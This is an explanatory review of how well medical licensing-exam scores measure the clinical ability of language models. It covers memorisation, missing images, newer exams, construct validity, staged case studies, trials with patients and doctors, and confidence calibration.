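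The experiment is also a poor test of whether models have memorised the questions. A model that has memorised the wording of the correct answer could detect that it is missing, which would help it choose "none". If "none" kept the correct answer's letter, a model that had memorised only the letter would answer correctly without using the text of the options. The drop in scores is better evidence that models compare the options and choose the most familiar or plausible one.

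Newer models made far fewer such errors in Afrasyab's 2026 test, at least when they were given a hint that the answer might be missing. The large losses of early 2025 may therefore not apply to current models.

### Leaving out the picture

Some licensing questions come with a photograph, scan or graph. Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the text of these questions. It still correctly answered 79.6% of the 49 sample items that referred to an image, compared with 87.8% of the items without one.

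Many of the pictures are not needed to answer the questions, so a model that answers correctly without them is not necessarily using a trick. In one question, a man has had heartburn for ten years after late or spicy meals, and a photograph shows the lower end of his oesophagus. His history alone points to acid reflux. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how it had answered without the photograph, its reply was that the history was enough. That reply does not prove how GPT-4 reached its answer, but a doctor could also say that the history was enough.

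On the larger set of self-assessment questions, GPT-4 scored 69.7% on 314 questions with images and 89.5% on the rest, which suggests that pictures do matter. GPT-4 never saw the images, so the gap may come from the missing information, from image questions being harder anyway, or from both.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) gave models the same questions with and without their images. The questions were picture cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, not licensing questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM cases but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA cases, so the text of the JAMA cases seems to contain most of the information needed to answer them.

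The team then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. The text might be only "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response when the image is missing.

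Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with diagnoses taken from other questions. Once they had replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the rate for guessing. Its earlier advantage over chance must therefore have come from the original set of options. GPT-5 may have picked the diagnosis that examiners most often make the answer in such a set. It may also have remembered the set itself, since a question as bare as "What is the diagnosis?" offers nothing else to remember. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because new options remove both kinds of help. With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%, presumably because unrelated diagnoses were easy to reject.

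Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's accuracy by about five points when the image was withheld. Gu and colleagues infer that the models treated "Unknown" as a weak wrong option rather than a way to abstain. If GPT-5 ruled out "Unknown" and guessed among the other four options, its chance of being right would rise from one in five to one in four, which is about the gain observed.

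Two of the other tests are less convincing. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points (ten questions) without the image and rose by 4.6 points (eight questions) with it. Gu and colleagues interpret the loss as reliance on the position of the answer and suggest that the gain may be random, but changes of such similar size could both be random. In the second test, they replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. It may have learned to link the questions with their old answers, but the researchers concede that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

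*Nature Medicine* published a version of these stress tests on 26 June 2026, according to a post by Topol (2026), a cardiologist who writes about medical AI. The post mentions GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5. Claude 3.5 was not among the six models in the 2025 paper. All three date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

### Questions newer than the model

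A model that relies on remembered questions should score lower on an exam newer than its training cutoff. The four open models that took the new Spanish exam scored slightly higher on it than on the older exams, which is evidence that memory did not raise their scores much.

A change in score can also come from a change in difficulty. Human results can help to correct for this, if the same kind of candidates took both exams:

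effect of memory ≈ (model's old score − model's new score) − (candidates' old score − candidates' new score)

Suppose a model scores 95% on an old exam and 90% on a new one, while candidates average 75% and 72%. The model's score fell five points and the candidates' average fell three, so memory accounts for about two points of the model's old score. This estimate assumes that a harder exam lowers both scores equally, which is doubtful when one of them is close to 100%.

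New exams have other weaknesses as a test. Examiners may reuse old questions or write close variants of them, so a new exam can contain material that is already online. A model can also lose points because medical guidelines changed after its training data ended, which has nothing to do with memorised questions. And a model that has learned from thousands of practice questions to answer typical cases by association will do well on a new exam too. The exam isn't contaminated in that case, but a good score still doesn't prove that the model reasons.

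*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can produce a new set of questions on demand, so researchers don't have to wait for the next exam. However, each new set also needs a reliable answer key.

Researchers can also write new questions in which the usual association leads to the wrong answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 such questions in the style of the USMLE. One describes a patient on a blood thinner, which normally suggests bleeding in the brain, but the text states that the patient has no brain. Another concerns a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists. About half of the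 questions included the option to seek more information.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, did best of the models with 52% right, while five physicians averaged 66%. Kim and colleagues limited the required knowledge to what a new medical graduate should have, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the errors. The result suggests that these older models often answered from familiar patterns even when the case contradicted them. It can't show how often they did so on ordinary licensing questions, where the familiar pattern usually leads to the right answer.

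### How memorised questions could distort self-assessment

When a model remembers a question, it answers correctly and is rightly confident. On a public test, such questions could make the model's confidence look more trustworthy than it would be on new questions. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose a model has memorised 60% of a public test and answers those questions correctly with 100% confidence. On the other 40%, its accuracy is 80% and its average confidence is 92%. A new test contains only questions like those it has not memorised.

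| Measure | Public test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 96.8% | 92% |
| Overconfidence | 4.8 points | 12 points |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.70 |

If *m* is the memorised share, the model's overconfidence on the public test is only 1 − *m* times its overconfidence on new questions. In this example, that is 0.4 × 12, or 4.8 points. The model appears well calibrated because it has memorised the answers to most of the test and can't get those questions wrong.

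AUROC, the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improves as well. For every 100 questions on the public test, the model has 60 memorised right answers, 32 other right answers and eight wrong ones. Each memorised answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. If the other right answers rank above a wrong one 70% of the time, then

AUROC = (60 × 1 + 32 × 0.70) / 92 = 0.90

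A doctor who relied on the public result would expect to identify most of the model's errors from its confidence, but would find that confidence much less useful on new cases. This difference is smaller if the model also gives 100% confidence to many of its wrong answers, as models often do when they state confidence as a number.

Corrections for overconfidence would also be too small. A developer who adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy on the public test would remove 4.8 points of overconfidence, but the model needs a correction of 12 points on new questions. For the same reason, if the model forecast 92% on the new exam because it scored 92% on the public one, the forecast would be 12 points too high.

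None of the studies discussed here tests this directly. Kim and colleagues came closest, because their questions were new when they tested the models. They gave each model each question 15 times, with tiny changes to the patient's age, and used the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. Even the best models were overconfident, and their Brier scores were much worse than on an existing set of 254 clinical questions. But the new questions were also designed to mislead, and a model that gives the same wrong answer 15 times because of a false cue will look overconfident whether or not it has memorised anything. Brier scores also usually get worse as accuracy falls towards 50%.

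By contrast, the open models' confidence held up on the new Spanish exam, though that exam may have been easier than the older ones.

An experiment with an open model could show whether training on exam questions changes the model's accuracy on them and how well it judges its own answers. Researchers would randomly split a set of unpublished questions in half and add one half, with answers, to the model's training data. The halves would be equally difficult apart from chance. The researchers would then compare the model's accuracy, ECE and AUROC on the two halves, and repeat the comparison with reworded versions of the questions it had seen. They could also vary how often each question appears in the training data, since one copy may have far less effect than a hundred.

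## What a licensing-exam score says about medical ability

Even if a model answered every licensing question from medical knowledge, without relying on memorised questions, its score would show only that it can answer licensing questions. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) object that researchers arbitrarily build medical benchmarks from licensing questions. They argue that a benchmark can show progress only if it captures the real-world tasks it stands for.

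### Why the exam works for people

A multiple-choice exam samples what candidates know, but doesn't test whether they can feel an enlarged liver or get a frightened patient to describe a pain. Medical boards can accept this because teachers have watched candidates with patients for years before they qualify, and most candidates go on to supervised work, where supervisors can still stop someone with good marks but poor judgement. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* explains that Spain's exam makes up 90% of the grade that ranks candidates for specialty training, and that those who win a place then spend four or five years as residents.

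In people, an exam score can indicate abilities that the exam doesn't measure, because the training that prepares them for the exam usually develops those abilities too. Someone who had memorised textbooks for ten years without meeting a patient might also get a top score, but it wouldn't prove that they were a good doctor. A language model's training is more like that person's than a medical student's.

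### From a pass to competence

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, use a framework from the testing theorist Michael Kane, who treats validity as a chain of inferences that is only as strong as its weakest link. For a licensing exam, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Premise | For a newly qualified doctor | For a current model |
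|---|---|---|
| The score correctly records the answers (scoring) | Holds | Holds, apart from errors in the answer key |
| A new set of similar questions would give a similar score (generalisation) | Holds well enough for exam boards to rely on it | Probable for text questions, but few studies repeat their runs or use new exams |
| Whoever scores well can also do the clinical work that the exam leaves out (extrapolation) | Usually holds, because training covers that work | Unproven, and the evidence differs by task |
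| Whoever can do that work is safe in the intended role (decision) | Supervision limits the harm if it is false | Depends on the role and needs its own trial |

For a model, the argument fails at the step from exam questions to clinical work. García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude much the same about their own data, where they consider only the scoring step well supported. A model may still be good at clinical work, but showing that requires a separate test.

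*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, as cited by García-Hidalgo and colleagues.

### Four Spanish exams

In January 2026, candidates for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy sat four exams with the same format. García-Hidalgo and colleagues gave the 839 valid questions to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. They tested each with a neutral prompt and an expert prompt, and ran each of the twelve configurations once.

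GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt did best, with 795 right answers (94.8%) across the four exams. On the medical exam it missed one question out of 203, while the average candidate got 65.3% right. The weakest configuration, Claude Haiku with the neutral prompt, got 85.2% overall. These scores are slightly lower than the models could have achieved, because the researchers left out the pictures that accompanied some nursing and pharmacy questions.

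A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, which psychologists call construct-irrelevant variance. Always choosing the longest option would have answered 34.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers found no clear sign that the models relied on such cues, but their check covered only a few surface features and could not detect whether the models had seen similar questions before.

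Claude Opus labeled GPT-5.2's explanations for 238 of its correct answers. Overall, it classed 59% as factual recall and 35% as clinical reasoning, but on the medical exam it classed 62% as clinical reasoning. No clinician checked the labels, and an explanation may not reflect how GPT-5.2 reached its answer.

#### Whether models and people find the same questions hard

The study's main measure compares the share of candidates who answered each of 828 questions correctly with the share of the twelve configurations that did. The rank correlation between the two shares, which depends only on how each orders the questions by difficulty, was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45).

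That number is hard to interpret alone, because all twelve configurations got 668 of the questions right. Those questions are tied for the models, however much they differ for people, and the ties lower the correlation. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated models that differ from people only in being better. Each question has a single difficulty, set by the candidates' results, and the models have the same advantage Δ on every question:

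log-odds that a model is right = log-odds that a candidate is right + Δ

If the advantage multiplied the odds of a right answer by 20, a model would have a 95% chance of correctly answering a question that 50% of candidates get right, and an 83% chance on one that 20% get right. The researchers chose the size of the advantage, Δ, so that the simulated models had the same average score as the real ones. Over 2,000 simulations, the expected correlation was 0.63, and no simulation produced one as low as 0.40. In the real results, all twelve configurations also correctly answered 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right, while the simulation predicted about 51 such questions.

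So the models did not behave like uniformly better candidates. Part of the gap could still come from the choice of configurations, since one model given two prompts will usually choose the same answer. If the simulation treated the twelve configurations as independent, and each had an 83% chance of answering a question correctly, all twelve would be right only 11% of the time. If they always agreed, all twelve would be right 83% of the time. Agreement between related configurations would therefore increase the number of questions that all of them get right and lower the correlation, even if one scale of difficulty applied to both people and models.

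Kim and colleagues wrote 100 questions on which familiar patterns mislead. On the 20 that most of their five doctors got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%, almost the same as its 52% overall. This fits the idea that the scales differ, but 20 questions are too few to settle it.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues present their simulation as evidence against one account, in which models have a uniform advantage. It doesn't rule out every account with a single scale of difficulty or establish that models and people draw on separate abilities. They had one year's exams, one run per configuration and no data on individual candidates. They conclude that a high score is not equivalent evidence of competence in a model and in a person. They don't claim that models would do badly in a clinic or that the exams are unsuitable for people.

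A model's score is harder to interpret than a person's because success on hard questions is weaker evidence of success on easier ones in a model. Within these exams, though, most configurations correctly answered every question that at least 80% of candidates got right. When the models were wrong, they chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time, about as often as they would have if they had picked wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates.

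### Working through a case in stages

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on something closer to a doctor's work. The models worked through 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference, one stage at a time. They had to pick out the conditions that might explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, but the models often failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions. According to a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information.

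The 80% figure sounds worse than it is because these questions ask for all the options that apply, and a response failed unless it included every right option and no wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). In the researchers' regression, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 21 points below accuracy on final diagnosis, which is still a large gap. A licensing question that asks only for the most likely cause would not reveal it.

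Rao and colleagues also propose a new score, PrIME-LLM, to reward balanced ability. They plot a model's accuracy on the five question types as a five-sided shape and divide its area by that of a perfect model's shape. If the accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅, then

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

They argue that this shows differences that raw accuracy hides, because the scores range from 0.64 to 0.78. But most of that spread comes from how the score is calculated. When all five accuracies equal *a*, the score is *a*², so accuracies from 0.81 to 0.90 become scores from 0.66 to 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

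The study has other limits. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the results understate what the newer models can do. One medical student marked each response. No doctors took the test, so the study can't support the paper's claim that clinicians keep several possibilities open while models settle on one too early.

### Where models match or beat doctors

Models have done better than physicians on other tests. Reason's *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026) describes experiments published in *Science* in April 2026 with a preview of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. On case studies, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for physicians. On five cases that asked for the next steps in care, the model averaged 89% and physicians averaged 34%. At the first stage of emergency cases, when little information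 was available, the model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis 67.1% of the time. Two experienced physicians did so 55.3% and 50.0% of the time.

That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are weak early in a case, although the measures differ. A list of possible diagnoses can include the right one and still fail all-or-nothing marking. The choice of test matters even for closely related models. On the misleading questions that Kim and colleagues wrote, o1 got 48% right, well below the physicians' average.

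Diagnosis is also only part of a physician's job. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that even the strongest of 95 models was unreliable on everyday documentation in BRIDGE, a benchmark of 87 tasks built from real clinical data. Xi (2026), *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarizes research on 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Higher spending could mean more thorough care or more wasteful care. A licensing question rarely distinguishes the two, because a candidate who must choose one option can't order too many tests.

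### Models in the hands of patients and doctors

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the link between exam questions and practical use. In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios and said which conditions might be involved and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

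Working alone from the full text, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group, and were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

Information got lost in both directions between users and the model. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it worked alone, but mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations with users. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users also often left the model's correct suggestions out of their final answers.

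Bean and colleagues also selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. For every combination of model and scenario, the model's accuracy on these questions was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. The two measures were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a MedQA score above 80% coincided with a user score below 20%. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap, because each scenario had only about 24 questions and the MedQA scores were therefore noisy. With only three models, the comparison also shows more about which scenarios went well than about which model to choose. All three models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at getting missing details from users.

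Trained users have done better, at least on written cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a Pakistani trial in which 58 doctors worked through six cases. Doctors with a model averaged 71.4% on a scale of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without one. The model alone did better overall than doctors working with it, but those doctors did better than the model in about a third of cases.

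The benefits are harder to find with real patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a model that reviewed their notes. Experts who read a sample of the notes more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the model group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible.

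Google tested its conversational system AMIE on 98 patients at one hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians monitored all the chats and that none met the study's safety criteria for ending it early. The true rate of chats that meet those criteria could still be as high as 3%. The physicians made corrections or additions in up to six chats. The study had no comparison group, so the title of Google's own notice, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), goes further than the study's design can support.

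### What exam scores are still good for

Exam scores have advantages over these trials. A program can mark a thousand answers in minutes, and every model is graded on the same questions with the same answer key. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

A low score is also more informative than a high one, because a model that can't recognise the right treatment among four options is unlikely to propose it unprompted. On the January 2026 medical exam, GPT-5.2 made almost no errors, but the four open models that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested showed clear weaknesses, answering between 66% and 79% of the questions correctly.

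The rise in scores since 2020 reflects more than learning the test. Current models do well on new exams, and in the study by Rao and colleagues, newer versions generally beat older ones on staged cases too. Good medical advice requires medical knowledge, and exam scores are reasonable evidence that models have gained a great deal of it.

The exam stops distinguishing between models near the top of the scale. In the Spanish comparison, all twelve configurations got the same 668 of the 828 questions right and the same ten wrong, so only the other 150 affected their ranking. The six GPT-5.2 configurations and the two for Claude Opus scored between 93.4% and 94.8%, well within one another's margins of error. In psychology, the best score was 92.9%, but the researchers' human experts agreed with the official key on only 88.1% of questions, so some of the remaining differences may concern disputed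 answers. Two models that both score 94% could differ widely in how they question a patient or respond to missing information, and more questions of the same type wouldn't reveal the difference.

### What a confidence rating would add for a user

A patient or doctor has to decide whether to trust a particular answer, and participants in the study by Bean and colleagues were poor at this. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking from the suggestions at random. A confidence rating that separated correct suggestions from incorrect ones could have helped.

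Recent models may be able to give such a rating on exam questions. When García-Hidalgo and colleagues asked for a certainty from 1 to 100, GPT-5.2's ratings had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, far above the 0.68 for GPT-5 on the Polish gastroenterology exam. In the best configuration, average confidence was 27.6 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Ten of the twelve configurations were underconfident overall, and the two with Claude Haiku were overconfident. The best configuration made 48 errors, so its AUROC is fairly precise. But 34 of the questions lacked their pictures, and giving those answers low ratings requires little ability to judge one's own medical knowledge.

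A model that rates its confidence accurately on exam questions may not do so with patients. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, described to Managed Healthcare Executive models that reported the same numerical confidence for a patient from an unfamiliar setting as for a textbook case. This is an observation rather than a measured rate, but users would most need a warning in unfamiliar cases like these.

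Users also have to respond sensibly to a system's confidence, and they sometimes trust it too much or too little. One participant in the UK study justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert, and rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases. The experts considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified. Most of those were probably failures to follow the advice, since nearly all of it was sound.

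None of these trials varied whether users saw a confidence rating, so they can't show whether one would improve decisions. Researchers could test this by showing ratings to a random half of users and recording how often each group accepts right advice and how often it accepts wrong advice. Suppose that without ratings, users accept 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. If ratings raised these figures to 80% and 50%, users would trust the model more without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If acceptance of right advice rose to 80% while acceptance of wrong advice fell to 15%, the ratings would be helping users make that distinction.
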